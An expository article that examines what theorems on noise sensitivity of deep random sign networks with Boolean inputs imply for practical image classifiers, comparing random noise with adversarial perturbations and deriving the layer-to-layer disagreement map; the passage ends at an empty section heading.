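# Deep networks with Boolean inputs and sign activations: what theorems about them say about practical networks

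## The simplified model and the argument built on it

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as "car" or "aeroplane" to an image. A deep neural network is one way to build such a function from many copies of one small calculation. Each copy, called a neuron, multiplies each number in a list by a weight and adds up the products. It then adds a constant, the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function, the activation.

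Suppose a neuron receives the inputs +1, −1 and +1 and has weights 0.5, 2 and 1. The weighted sum is −0.5. If the activation keeps only the sign, the neuron outputs −1, even though two of its three inputs are positive, because the negative input's weight is larger than the other two combined. A bias term of 1 would raise the sum to 0.5 and change the output to +1. Practitioners mostly use other activations. The most familiar is ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so here it would output 0 without the bias and 0.5 with it.

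Neurons come in layers. All the neurons in a layer receive the same inputs, each with its own weights, and their outputs are the inputs of the next layer. The number of neurons in a layer is its width, and the number of layers is the depth of the network. If $x_{t-1}$ is the list of outputs of one layer, the next layer computes

$$x_t = \sigma(W_t x_{t-1} + b_t),$$

where the matrix $W_t$ holds the weights, the vector $b_t$ holds the bias terms and $\sigma$ is the activation, applied to each entry separately.

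The weights start as random numbers, often drawn independently from a Gaussian (normal) distribution. A training algorithm then repeatedly runs the network on examples with known labels, measures the errors with a loss function, and adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. The algorithm uses derivatives to choose these adjustments, so the activation must have a useful slope. The sign function does not have one, because it is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps.

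### The observation

Networks trained in this way can be very accurate and still fail on inputs that look almost identical to ones they classify correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took correctly classified images and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They found a barely visible one for every image they tried, in every network they studied. In their printed examples for AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, changes averaging about 0.65% of a pixel's full range caused every picture to be labeled "ostrich". Many altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data. An adversarial perturbation is a small input change like these, chosen with knowledge of the network to change its output. More than a decade of work has not removed the problem. Salvatore,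 Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe a standard image network whose accuracy falls from 94.78% on ordinary test images to 0% when an attacker may shift each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range.

### The model

In *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist (2023) took this observation as the starting point for a theorem about whether tiny changes to a typical input alter the output of a typical classifier. Any classifier that uses both of its labels has some fragile inputs, because if one input is turned into another with a different label in tiny steps, the label must switch at some step. The open question is how common fragile inputs are. To make it precise, Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist draw the input at random and ask for the probability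 that a small change to it alters the output.

They then simplify the network. The input is a string $\omega_0$ of $n$ plus or minus ones. Each layer is the sign of a weight matrix times the layer before,

$$\omega_t = \operatorname{sign}(W_t\,\omega_{t-1}), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T,$$

and the output is

$$f(\omega_0) = h(\omega_T),$$

where $h$ is a Boolean function, meaning a rule that gives every string of plus or minus ones an output of plus or minus one. The most common choice of $h$ is one more sign neuron. The whole network $f$ is then a Boolean function too. A network in which every neuron outputs only the sign of its weighted sum is a sign network, and this one has no bias terms.

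In the simplest version, called a random network, every layer has width $n$, and every weight is drawn independently from the standard Gaussian distribution, as at the start of training. The depth $T$ may depend on $n$. The analysis also covers a version with correlated weights and a convolutional version, in which each neuron takes input from only a short stretch of the previous layer.

For the random network with independent weights, they prove that the effect of input noise depends on depth. If the depth grows without bound as $n$ grows, most such networks are noise sensitive, meaning that flipping a small random share of the input bits leaves the new output nearly uncorrelated with the old one. If the depth stays bounded and $h$ is stable, flipping a small enough random share of the bits rarely changes the output.

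### Why the simplifications help

The proofs compare two runs of the same network, one on the original string and one on the altered string. At each layer they track only the disagreement fraction $v$, which is the share of positions where the two runs differ. In an ordinary network, $v$ would be far too little information to predict what happens at the next layer. Each simplification removes something else that the proofs would otherwise have to track.

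Every Boolean input, written as a vector of $n$ plus or minus ones, has length $\sqrt{n}$, so $v$ alone fixes the angle between two inputs. Two photographs can differ in overall brightness as well as in direction, and one number cannot record both. Restricting inputs to bits also makes it possible to use the existing theory of Boolean functions, which already defined sensitivity and stability and had tools for proving results about them.

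With sign activations, the output of a layer is again a string of plus or minus ones, so an argument about one layer applies unchanged to the next. A ReLU layer would instead output zeros and positive numbers of various sizes, so the argument for the next layer would have to handle a different kind of input. *On the Robustness of Statistical Models* (Zetterqvist, 2023) points out that a sign neuron is also a weighted majority vote, a standard example in the Boolean theory.

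Leaving out bias terms makes each neuron easier to analyze. A neuron's weighted sum has two parts, one from the positions where the two strings agree and one from the positions where they differ. Going from the first string to the second leaves the first part unchanged and reverses the sign of the second, so the neuron's output flips exactly when the second part is larger in absolute value. A bias term would add a constant to the first part, making two otherwise similar quantities harder to compare. It would also break the symmetry by which reversing every bit of a layer's input reverses every bit of its output. Because of this symmetry, a pair of strings with disagreement fraction $1-v$ behaves as the mirror image of a pair with disagreement fraction $v$.

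When the weights are independent Gaussians, the two parts of the sum are independent Gaussian variables with variances $n(1-v)$ and $nv$, regardless of the starting strings or where the differences lie. The probability of a flip therefore depends only on $v$. Each neuron in the layer has its own weights, so given $v$ the neurons flip independently, like $n$ tosses of the same biased coin. The next layer has fresh weights, so the earlier history of the two runs is irrelevant. The number of disagreements is then a Markov chain, a random process whose next value depends only on its present one. A network of width 1,000 and depth 10 has ten million weights in its layers, but the chain has only 1,001 possible states. This simplification does not apply to trained weights, because they depend on the data and on one another.

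The inputs are uniform, meaning that each bit is a fair coin flip, and the noise flips each bit independently with the same small probability. These assumptions guarantee that, for any Boolean function, the covariance between the outputs before and after the noise is never negative. So if the average covariance over all random networks is close to zero, the covariance must also be close to zero for most individual networks, because no negative values can cancel positive ones.

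A large $n$ reduces the effect of chance in the coin tosses. The share of neurons that flip has a standard deviation of at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, which is 0.05 for a width of 100 and 0.005 for a width of 10,000. In a very wide network, the chain therefore follows an almost fixed path for a long time, and one can find that path by studying an ordinary function of $v$.

### What the authors claim for it

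Jonasson and colleagues call their setting "fairly far removed from practical settings", particularly because of the uniform distribution over inputs and noise. They regard the paper, published in the probability journal *Stochastic Processes and their Applications*, as mostly a contribution to the study of Boolean functions, inspired by a phenomenon in neural networks, and only secondarily as applied machine learning. They still describe it as a first step towards understanding why deep networks are not robust and, to their knowledge, the first strictly rigorous one.

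They defend some of the simplifications more than others. They suggest that the sign function is arguably "the ideal" activation, since an activation is meant to decide whether a neuron fires, and that people avoid it only because it makes training hard. They justify random weights more loosely. Training usually starts from random weights and often adds randomness along the way. The loss function usually has many local minima, so the random start affects which one the algorithm heads for, and practitioners commonly stop before it gets there. But the authors fit no model to data. Their correlated weights are a tractable example of the dependence that training creates, and they do not expect real trained weights to look like that. Zetterqvist is blunter in the thesis, which includes the joint paper, calling it "a little far-fetched" to read the correlation as a trace of training and saying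 that the results hold only for untrained models.

### From the theorem to practice

Deep random sign networks are provably fragile, and deep networks in use are observed to be fragile, so one might think that depth itself is to blame and that the theorem shows how. Nothing above claims that the theorem explains why trained image classifiers fail. Drawing that conclusion from the mathematics requires five premises.

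1. **The property proved is the fragility observed.** The theorem concerns random flips, averaged over random inputs. The attacks of Szegedy and colleagues use changes that a search procedure selects for one image and one network. The motivating examples slide between the two. In the 2023 paper, a tiny amount of random noise turns a fish into a dog. When one of its authors returned to the subject, in Jonasson (2026), *Annealed correlation and quenched noise sensitivity in biased deep neural networks*, the example was a car that becomes an aeroplane after "well-chosen perturbations".

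2. **Sign activations stand in for those in use.** A sign neuron whose weighted sum is barely above zero gives the same output as one whose sum is enormous, and a small change can push the first one all the way from +1 to −1. ReLU has no such jump. It is easy to take this premise for granted: Li and Mossel (2025), in *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions*, describe the 2023 paper in passing as a study of ReLU networks, though its model has only sign activations.

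3. **Missing bias terms and uniform Boolean inputs do not drive the result.** Three separate assumptions sit here. Networks in use normally have bias terms, their inputs are usually not strings of bits, and photographs or handwritten digits are nothing like fair coin flips. The result could survive the loss of one of these assumptions and fail without another. The 2023 paper left the question of bias terms open, and Jonasson took it up three years later.

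4. **Random weights stand in for trained ones.** The theorem describes a network that has not yet seen any data and cannot tell a car from an aeroplane. The worrying observation is about networks that can. For the theorem to bear on them, whatever makes the random network fragile has to survive training, or training has to produce something similar.

5. **Practical sizes are within reach of statements about $n$ going to infinity.** Noise sensitivity is a property of a sequence of functions, one for each $n$, so strictly speaking no single network has it or lacks it. Real inputs are large but finite. The handwritten digits that Szegedy and colleagues used have 784 pixels, and the two kinds of colour image that Salvatore and colleagues study have 3,072 and 150,528 pixel values. Depth matters as well as width, since the sensitivity result needs a depth that grows with $n$, and a network in use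 has one fixed depth. Whether 20 or 100 layers count as "deep" in the sense of the theorem depends on how quickly the disagreement fraction climbs from one layer to the next.

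## Random noise and chosen perturbations

The theorem about deep random sign networks concerns random flips, but the failures that motivated it came from changes that someone had searched for. A function can withstand random flips and still fail under changes chosen this way. Exact definitions and a few functions simple enough to calculate with help explain how.

### Noise sensitivity and noise stability

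*Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions and Applications to Percolation* (Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm, 2000) introduced both notions. Let $\omega$ be a uniformly random input and $\omega^\epsilon$ its noisy copy, in which each bit flips with probability $\epsilon$. In the paper's original definition, a function is noise sensitive if, for all but a small set of inputs $\omega$, knowing $\omega$ barely helps to predict the function's output on $\omega^\epsilon$.

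Jonasson and colleagues work with an equivalent condition on the covariance. Take one Boolean function $f_n$ for each $n$. The sequence is noise sensitive if the outputs on the original and on the noisy copy become uncorrelated as $n$ grows, whatever the noise rate (above 0 and up to 1/2):

$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(f_n(\omega), f_n(\omega^\epsilon)\big) \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

It is noise stable if the probability that noise changes the output, taken at its largest over all $n$, goes to zero with the noise rate:

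$$\sup_n\, P\big(f_n(\omega) \neq f_n(\omega^\epsilon)\big) \to 0 \quad \text{as } \epsilon \to 0.$$

Sensitivity fixes the noise rate, however small, and lets $n$ grow, whereas stability requires a single noise rate to work for every $n$. Stability therefore needs the supremum over $n$. For any one function, the probability that the output flips goes to zero with $\epsilon$ anyway, because the chance that the noise changes any bit goes to zero. The convention for $\epsilon$ varies between authors. *Noise sensitivity of Boolean functions and percolation* (Garban and Steif, 2011) replaces each bit by a fresh coin toss with probability $\epsilon$. The toss leaves the bit unchanged half the time, so this $\epsilon$ is twice the rate at which bits flip.

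A short identity connects the two definitions. The product of two outputs is $+1$ when they agree and $-1$ when they differ, so its mean is one minus twice the flip probability. Subtracting the square of the mean output and rearranging gives

$$P\big(f(\omega) \neq f(\omega^\epsilon)\big) = \tfrac12\Big[\operatorname{Var} f(\omega) - \operatorname{Cov}\big(f(\omega), f(\omega^\epsilon)\big)\Big].$$

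A function is balanced if it outputs $+1$ on exactly half of all inputs. Its variance is then 1, and a covariance near zero means that the noise changes the output about half the time, as often as two independent coin tosses differ.

The covariance has a formula of its own. One can write any Boolean function as a weighted sum of products of input bits, with a weight $\hat f(S)$ for the product over each set $S$ of positions. Benjamini and colleagues use the fact that noise shrinks the expected value of a product of $k$ bits by the factor $(1-2\epsilon)^k$. It follows that

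$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(f(\omega), f(\omega^\epsilon)\big) = \sum_{S \neq \emptyset} \hat f(S)^2 (1-2\epsilon)^{|S|}.$$

No term is negative, so the covariance of a Boolean function under this noise is never negative. Noise shrinks the contribution of products of many bits much more than that of products of a few bits. A noise sensitive function therefore has almost no weight on small non-empty sets, while a noise stable function has almost all its weight on sets of bounded size.

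### Simple cases

Parity multiplies all $n$ bits together. Its expansion has a single term, with $|S| = n$, so its covariance is $(1-2\epsilon)^n$. With 10,000 bits and 1% noise, this is about $10^{-88}$. Parity is noise sensitive, and its covariance still goes to zero if the noise rate $\epsilon_n$ shrinks as $n$ grows, provided the expected number of flips $n\epsilon_n$ goes to infinity. Jonasson and colleagues call this stronger property quantitative noise sensitivity at level $\epsilon_n$. A sequence has it if the covariance goes to zero when the noise rate is $\epsilon_n$, where $\epsilon_n$ also goes to zero.

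A dictator is a function whose output equals one particular input bit. Noise changes the output with probability $\epsilon$, whatever $n$ is, so a dictator is noise stable.

A constant function has covariance zero and flip probability zero, so it counts as both sensitive and stable. Garban and Steif note that a sequence can be both only if its variance goes to zero. This follows from the identity above, because sensitivity makes the flip probability approach half the variance at every noise rate, and stability requires the flip probability to be small when the noise rate is small. A network that answers $+1$ to nearly every input satisfies the definition of noise sensitivity without being fragile. A sensitivity theorem is therefore evidence of fragility only if the outputs are reasonably balanced. If a sign network has no bias terms and ends in a single sign neuron, the reversal symmetry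 ensures that exactly half of the inputs give $+1$, ignoring ties.

Some functions are neither noise sensitive nor noise stable. One example uses a square grid in which each edge is open or closed at random. A crossing occurs when a path of open edges joins the left side to the right, and Benjamini and colleagues proved that this event is noise sensitive. The event that a crossing occurs and more than half of the edges are open is neither sensitive nor stable.

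Majority, the sign of the sum of the bits, is noise stable, and so is every weighted majority. Benjamini and colleagues bounded the probability that the output flips by a constant times $\epsilon^{1/4}$, for all weights and thresholds. Peres's *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority* improved this bound to $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and showed that the exponent 1/2 is the best possible. A sign neuron is a weighted majority whose bias sets the threshold. So if each bit of a uniformly random input flips with probability 1%, a single sign neuron changes its output at most 20% of the time, for any weights and bias, trained or untrained. Noise sensitivity in a sign network must therefore come from combining neurons.

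### One network or the average network

In a random network, the function $f$ is random as well as the input and the noise, so Jonasson and colleagues define two kinds of noise sensitivity. Noise sensitivity is quenched if most individual networks have it, meaning that for every $\delta > 0$, at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the networks have covariance at most $\delta$ once $n$ is large enough. It is annealed if the covariance goes to zero when one averages over the network, the input and the noise together.

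The two are related by a standard decomposition of covariance:

$$\operatorname{Cov}_{f,\omega,\omega^\epsilon}\big(f(\omega), f(\omega^\epsilon)\big) = E_f\Big[\operatorname{Cov}_{\omega,\omega^\epsilon}\big(f(\omega), f(\omega^\epsilon)\big)\Big] + \operatorname{Var}_f\big(E_\omega f(\omega)\big).$$

The first term on the right is the average covariance within a network, and the second measures how much the mean output varies between networks. Neither can be negative, so if the left side is small, both are. If the average covariance is at most $\delta^2$, at most a fraction $\delta$ of networks have a covariance above $\delta$, so annealed sensitivity implies quenched sensitivity. The converse also requires the variance of the mean output to go to zero.

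An extreme case shows why the condition is needed. Suppose a single coin toss selects either the constant function $+1$ or the constant function $-1$. Each constant has covariance zero, so quenched sensitivity holds trivially. But averaged over the toss, the output is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and the two runs always agree, so the annealed covariance is 1. Sign networks without bias terms avoid this problem when the last step is a sign neuron, because they all have mean output zero, but adding bias terms can reintroduce it.

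Jonasson and colleagues prove that quenched and annealed noise stability are equivalent, so stability has no such gap. Its definition uses a flip probability, with no mean to subtract.

### The distance to another output

An attacker does not draw a perturbation at random, so the natural measure of vulnerability has no noise distribution in it. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ. For an input $\omega$, let

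$$d_f(\omega) = \min\{\text{Hamming distance from } \omega \text{ to } \omega' : f(\omega') \neq f(\omega)\}.$$

An input's distance to the decision boundary is the smallest number of bit flips that can change the output when the bits are chosen rather than random. A function is adversarially vulnerable if this distance is small compared with the number of input bits, $n$, for typical inputs.

The majority function on 10,000 ±1 bits shows how much the effects of random and chosen perturbations can differ. The sum of the bits is on average about $\sqrt{2n/\pi} \approx 80$ away from zero. Flipping a bit in the majority moves the sum 2 closer to zero, so about 40 chosen flips, or 0.4% of the bits, are enough to change the output on a typical input.

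Random noise at 1% flips about 100 bits, which is more than twice as many. But it flips bits on both sides, and the effects mostly cancel. The sum typically moves by about $2\sqrt{100} = 20$, too little to overturn a lead of 80. Peres gives a short argument for the exact probability. For large $n$, the two sums, before and after the noise, behave like Gaussian variables with correlation $1-2\epsilon$. One can picture them as the horizontal coordinate of a random point in the plane before and after a rotation by an angle $\alpha$ with $\cos\alpha = 1-2\epsilon$. All directions are equally likely, so the rotation changes the sign of that coordinate with probability $\alpha/\pi$, and

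$$P\big(f(\omega) \neq f(\omega^\epsilon)\big) \to \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos(1-2\epsilon) \approx \frac{2}{\pi}\sqrt{\epsilon}.$$

At 1% noise, the limit is 6.4%. According to *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions* (2014), the error in using the limit is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.01 here, so the figure is best given as "about 6%". An attacker who can choose which 100 bits to flip can change the output for about 95% of inputs.

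| Function of 10,000 bits | Chance that 1% random noise changes the output | Chosen flips for a typical input | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50% | 1 | noise sensitive |
| Majority | about 6% | about 40 | noise stable |
| Dictator | 1% | 1 | noise stable |
| Constant | 0% | impossible | both |

The dictator is the most stable balanced function under random noise, because the covariance formula shows that no balanced function can have a covariance above $1-2\epsilon$, which is the dictator's. Parity is at the opposite extreme. For both functions, however, one well-chosen flip changes the output on every input.

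*Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) considers an electoral college, in which equal districts vote by majority and the majority of districts decides the final result. The square root in the majority formula then applies twice, so the flip probability is of order $\epsilon^{1/4}$. With 1% noise, about 6% of district results change, and applying the formula again gives about a 16% chance that the final result changes, more than double the chance with one layer of voting.

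### Sensitivity implies closeness, but so does almost anything

If a balanced function is noise sensitive, it is also adversarially vulnerable. By the prediction form of the definition, for nearly every input, about half of the noisy copies have the other output. A noisy copy usually differs from the original in about $\epsilon n$ bits, so an input with the other output lies within about $\epsilon n$ flips. This holds for every fixed $\epsilon$, however small, so for nearly every input, the distance to an input with the other output is a vanishing share of $n$.

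The converse fails, as majority and the dictator show, and for a very general reason. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) studied classifiers whose inputs are uniformly random strings of $n$ bits. It used an isoperimetric inequality, a result about how quickly a set grows when one adds everything close to it. Among sets of bit strings of a given size, the slowest-growing are Hamming balls, which contain all the strings within some distance of a centre. From this, the paper showed that when $n$ is large and a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, an attacker who may change $1.17\sqrt{n}$ bits can always raise the error to 50%, and $2.34\sqrt{n}$ bits are enough for 99%.

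For any balanced function, the same inequality applies to the set of inputs with output $+1$ and to the set with output $-1$. It follows that for large $n$, an attacker can change the output on at least 98% of inputs by flipping at most about $1.16\sqrt{n}$ chosen bits. With 10,000 bits, that is about 116 flips. Majority requires the most flips, because each of its two sets is a Hamming ball.

So with uniform Boolean inputs, closeness to an input with a different output is a property of the space more than of the network. A theorem about noise sensitivity implies a shorter distance than the one every balanced function already has only if it holds at a noise level $\epsilon_n$ below roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$. At higher levels, it still shows that random flips are enough to change the output. Diochnos and colleagues say that their bounds do not cover the distributions that produce images or voices.

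### What to measure in a classifier

The outputs of a real classifier, unlike those of a random one, can be checked against correct labels. Diochnos and colleagues found three definitions of a successful attack in the literature. One compares the new output with the old output, another with the true label of the original input, and the third with the true label of the altered input. The choice rarely matters for photographs, because the attacker starts from a correctly classified picture and a change too small to see does not change the true label.

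For other classifiers, it can matter a great deal whether the output on a perturbed input is compared with the old output or with the true label. In one experiment, each input was 100 bits, and a learning algorithm had to discover a rule of the form "these bits are all one". When the true rule involved 20 bits, the algorithm almost never saw a positive example and kept its initial guess that all 100 bits must be one. Changing the classifier's answer then takes about 50 flips, because every zero must become a one. Making the classifier wrong takes only about 10 flips, because the input then satisfies the true rule but the classifier still rejects it. A random sign network has no true labels, so its new output can only be compared with its old one.

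For continuous inputs, many researchers measure stability by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. Liu and Hansen (2025), in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*, argue that this is the wrong measure for a classifier. The constant is infinite on any connected set of inputs that contains both labels, because the label must jump somewhere in the set. Leaving a gap between the classes makes the constant finite, but it then depends on the width of the gap and on the numbers used as labels. Labelling the classes 0 and 1000 instead of 0 and 1 makes the constant a thousand times larger without changing the classification.

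They instead measure the distance from an input $x$ to the nearest input with a different label, which is the continuous version of $d_f$. Integrating this distance over all inputs gives a single score, the class stability. A simple step function scores higher than the same function with a few isolated wrong points, and a function that takes one label on rational numbers and another on irrational ones scores zero. They also define a version that ignores sets of zero volume, so isolated points don't affect it. Anyone using the score has to decide whether to count wrong answers that random sampling would never find, and for security these presumably should count.

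Liu and Hansen then prove that, for any classification function on a bounded, closed region, some neural network agrees with the function except on a set of arbitrarily small volume and has a class stability (in the version that ignores sets of zero volume) at most slightly lower than the function's. So limits on what neural networks can represent do not force them to be fragile. Liu and Hansen leave open whether an algorithm can find the stable networks. In some related problems, good networks provably exist but no algorithm can compute them beyond a certain accuracy.

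### Trained networks under both kinds of perturbation

Applying random and chosen changes to the same inputs can test whether they reveal the same weakness. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did this with images in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*. They split three standard image collections into two-class problems, such as aeroplanes against cats, and trained a convolutional network on each. For every correctly classified image, they computed the direction in which the loss rises fastest and looked for the shortest step in that direction that changed the predicted label. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each successfully attacked image, with lengths up to 1, 2, 5 or 10 times that of the successful attack. They also ran a smaller version of the test on two ready-made networks for ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes.

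They counted an image as failing under random noise if any one of the 2,000 perturbations changed its label. The results for images outside the training set, with medians over a group of two-class problems in the top three rows, were:

| Images | Accuracy | Attack succeeds | Random, 2 times as long | Random, 5 times | Random, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 95.80% | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
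| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 99.4% | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98.51% | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.52% | 97.07% | – | – | 1.4% |

The criterion understates how robust the networks are to random noise. For one cat picture that failed at ten times the attack length, only 4.15% of the random perturbations changed the label, and for one aeroplane picture only 0.2% did.

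This is hard to reconcile with noise sensitivity. A noise-sensitive two-class network with balanced outputs would change its answer under about half of all small random perturbations. In the CIFAR-10 problems, fewer than 1 in 500 of the vulnerable images changed label under any of 2,000 random perturbations up to twice as long as the attack. These measurements come from particular networks with continuous inputs, so they cannot refute an asymptotic claim about Boolean functions. But the trained networks seem much more like majority than like parity, and the premise fails as it stands because the property in the theorem is different from the fragility that people observe.

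Sutton and colleagues explain the gap with geometry. Suppose the boundary between two classes is flat and lies at distance $r$ from an image with $n$ pixel values. If one adds noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $R \ge r$, the probability of crossing the boundary is at most

$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{r^2}{R^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

The reason is the same cancellation as in the majority function. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and for a random vector of length $R$ its length is typically about $R/\sqrt{n}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so noise ten times as long as the distance to the boundary typically moves the image less than a fifth of the way there. The bound then gives a chance of about one in ten million per perturbation of crossing the boundary.

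At the predicted rate of one in ten million, 2,000 tries per image would cross the boundary for about 0.02% of the images, but in the experiment they did so for 40%. Real boundaries are curved, and the attack gives only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, so for some images the noise was more than ten times the true distance. Treating the boundary as flat predicts the direction of the effect correctly, but its estimate of the size is unreliable.

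An exception arises when the two classes touch, with no margin between them, because most points in high dimension then lie extremely close to the boundary. For one such arrangement, Sutton and colleagues prove that the probability of random noise changing a label does not vanish as the dimension grows. Majority with uniform Boolean inputs is similar. With 10,000 bits, every input is a vector of length 100, but the average distance to the dividing plane is only 0.8, so 1% noise still changes the outcome 6% of the time instead of almost never. By contrast, if a trained classifier keeps typical images a little way from the boundary, random tests miss the directions in which it is vulnerable.

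### Defences, and how things stand

Sutton and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images during training. This did little to reduce the success of attacks, and large noise lowered accuracy. The result suggests that fragility to random noise and fragility to chosen perturbations are different problems.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison on a larger scale, with 229 trained image models, seven datasets and 13 training methods. It measured robustness to random noise as the probability that the prediction stays correct, and tested robustness to chosen perturbations with four common attacks. In most cases, adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbations found by an attack, improved both kinds of robustness more than methods designed for random noise did. Those methods gave higher accuracy on unaltered images but less robustness to attacks. Part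 of this asymmetry follows from logic, because if no perturbation within some radius makes the network fail, random noise within that radius can't make it fail either.

Protecting a classifier against every perturbation also reduces its accuracy more than protecting it against most. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) includes a proof that, in certain high-dimensional settings, a classifier can withstand most perturbations and still be as accurate on ordinary inputs as the best possible classifier. The corresponding results for classifiers that withstand all perturbations show a loss of accuracy.

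Only the sensitivity to chosen changes therefore still needs explaining, and it is large even in networks built to resist them. RobustBench is a public leaderboard of image classifiers defended against such changes. In April 2026, its top model for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, came from a 2023 conference paper and had been trained with 50 million additional synthetic images. The model classifies 75.22% of ordinary test images correctly, and 42.66% under the strongest attack known against it.

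## Why deep random sign networks are noise sensitive

A single sign neuron is noise stable whatever its weights, so the noise sensitivity of a deep random sign network has to build up across layers. If two runs of the network differ in a fraction $v$ of the positions in one layer, a one-line formula gives the probability that any particular neuron in the next layer differs too.

### The disagreement map

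As before, split the neuron's weighted sum into a part $A$ from the positions where the two strings agree and a part $B$ from the positions where they differ. The output flips exactly when $|B| > |A|$. With independent standard Gaussian weights, one can write

$$A = \sqrt{n(1-v)}\;Y, \qquad B = \sqrt{nv}\;X,$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are independent standard Gaussians. The condition for a flip becomes

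$$|Y| < \sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}\;|X|.$$

Now plot $(X, Y)$ as a point in the plane. All directions from the origin are equally likely, because the joint density of two independent standard Gaussians depends only on the distance from the origin. The points that satisfy the condition fill two opposite wedges around the horizontal axis. Each wedge extends by an angle of $\arctan\sqrt{v/(1-v)}$ above the axis and by the same angle below it, so together they cover four such angles out of a full turn of $2\pi$. The probability of a flip is therefore

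$$g(v) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}.$$

Jonasson and colleagues call this lemma crucial, and everything they prove about networks with independent weights rests on it.

The same number has a second form. The rotation argument for majority is a case of what *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) calls Sheppard's formula, which Peres credits to a paper of 1899: two standard Gaussians with correlation $\rho$ have different signs with probability $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. The neuron's weighted sums for the two strings have correlation $1-2v$, so

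$$g(v) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos(1-2v).$$

For majority, the formula holds only for random inputs and only in the limit as the number of bits $n$ goes to infinity. For a neuron with Gaussian weights, it is exact for every $n$ and every pair of input strings, because the randomness comes from the weights.

### Why small changes grow

For small $v$, the arctangent is close to its argument, so $g(v) \approx \frac{2}{\pi}\sqrt{v}$. A disagreement of 1% in one layer becomes about 6.4% in the next. A disagreement a hundred times smaller, 0.01%, becomes about 0.64%, which is only ten times smaller.

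The square root comes from the same cancellation as in the majority function. A neuron's weighted sum is typically about $\sqrt{n}$ in size, and flipping $nv$ of its $n$ inputs changes the sum by order $\sqrt{nv}$. The neuron can flip only if its sum was within about that distance of zero, and the share of neurons this close to zero is of order $\sqrt{nv}/\sqrt{n} = \sqrt{v}$. Each neuron that flips switches fully between $+1$ and $-1$, so the next layer receives a few full-sized changes instead of many tiny ones.

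A single flipped bit therefore changes about $\frac{2}{\pi}\sqrt{n}$ neurons in the first layer, or about 20 when $n$ is 1,000 and 247 when $n$ is 150,528.

Growth on this scale requires neurons with many inputs. *Unbiased Random Threshold Networks Are Chaotic or Critical* (Sevim and Rikvold, 2007) derives the arctangent formula for a model of gene regulation and similar systems, in which each unit takes the sign of a weighted sum of some of the others. If every unit has $k$ inputs, a flipped unit feeds $k$ others on average, and each of those flips with probability $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{1}{\sqrt{k-1}}$. The expected number of new flips is exactly 1 when $k$ is 1 or 2, so the disturbance neither grows nor shrinks on average. With three inputs it is 1.18, and for large $k$ it grows like $\sqrt{k}$. In a fully connected layer, $k$ takes its largest value, $n$.

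### A chain that moves towards one half

Let $D_t$ be the number of positions in layer $t$ where the two runs differ. Given that $D_{t-1} = nv$, the neurons of layer $t$ flip independently with probability $g(v)$, so

$$D_t \sim \text{Bin}\big(n, g(v)\big).$$

This is the Markov chain on the numbers from 0 to $n$. The function $g(v)$ equals $v$ at $v = 0$, $1/2$ and $1$. Between 0 and 1/2, the graph of $g$ bends downwards, so it lies above the straight line joining its endpoints, and therefore $g(v) > v$. The symmetry $g(1-v) = 1-g(v)$ then gives $g(v) < v$ between 1/2 and 1, so the expected number of disagreements moves towards $n/2$ from either side.

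The chain can never leave 0 or $n$. Two identical copies of a layer produce identical copies of the next one, and two opposite copies produce opposite copies. But the chain moves rapidly away from any state close to these two, as the slope of $g$ shows:

$$g'(v) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{v(1-v)}}.$$

The slope is infinite at 0 and 1, so a tiny departure from perfect agreement grows by a large factor. At $v = 1/2$ the slope is $2/\pi \approx 0.64$, so near this point each layer removes about a third of the remaining distance from one half.

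In terms of the overlap $t = 1-2v$, the map is $t \mapsto \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin t$, so the overlap of any two inputs that are neither equal nor opposite shrinks towards zero with depth. In *A Mean Field Theory of Quantized Deep Networks*, Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2019) found that with sign activations, once the overlap is small, it falls by a factor of $e$ in fewer than three layers; without bias terms, this takes 2.2 layers. They argue that this harms learning, because the network's output soon carries no information about whether two inputs were similar.

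Physicists had studied the same chain in recurrent networks, which apply one fixed weight matrix repeatedly. There the chain is only an approximation, because the network's state depends on the matrix that will act on it next. Bastolla and Parisi, in *Attractors in fully asymmetric neural networks*, checked the approximation against simulations of 20 neurons. It was good for states 32 steps apart and noticeably worse for states two steps apart. The chain is exact in the model of Jonasson and colleagues because every layer has new weights.

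### Eight layers from a single flip

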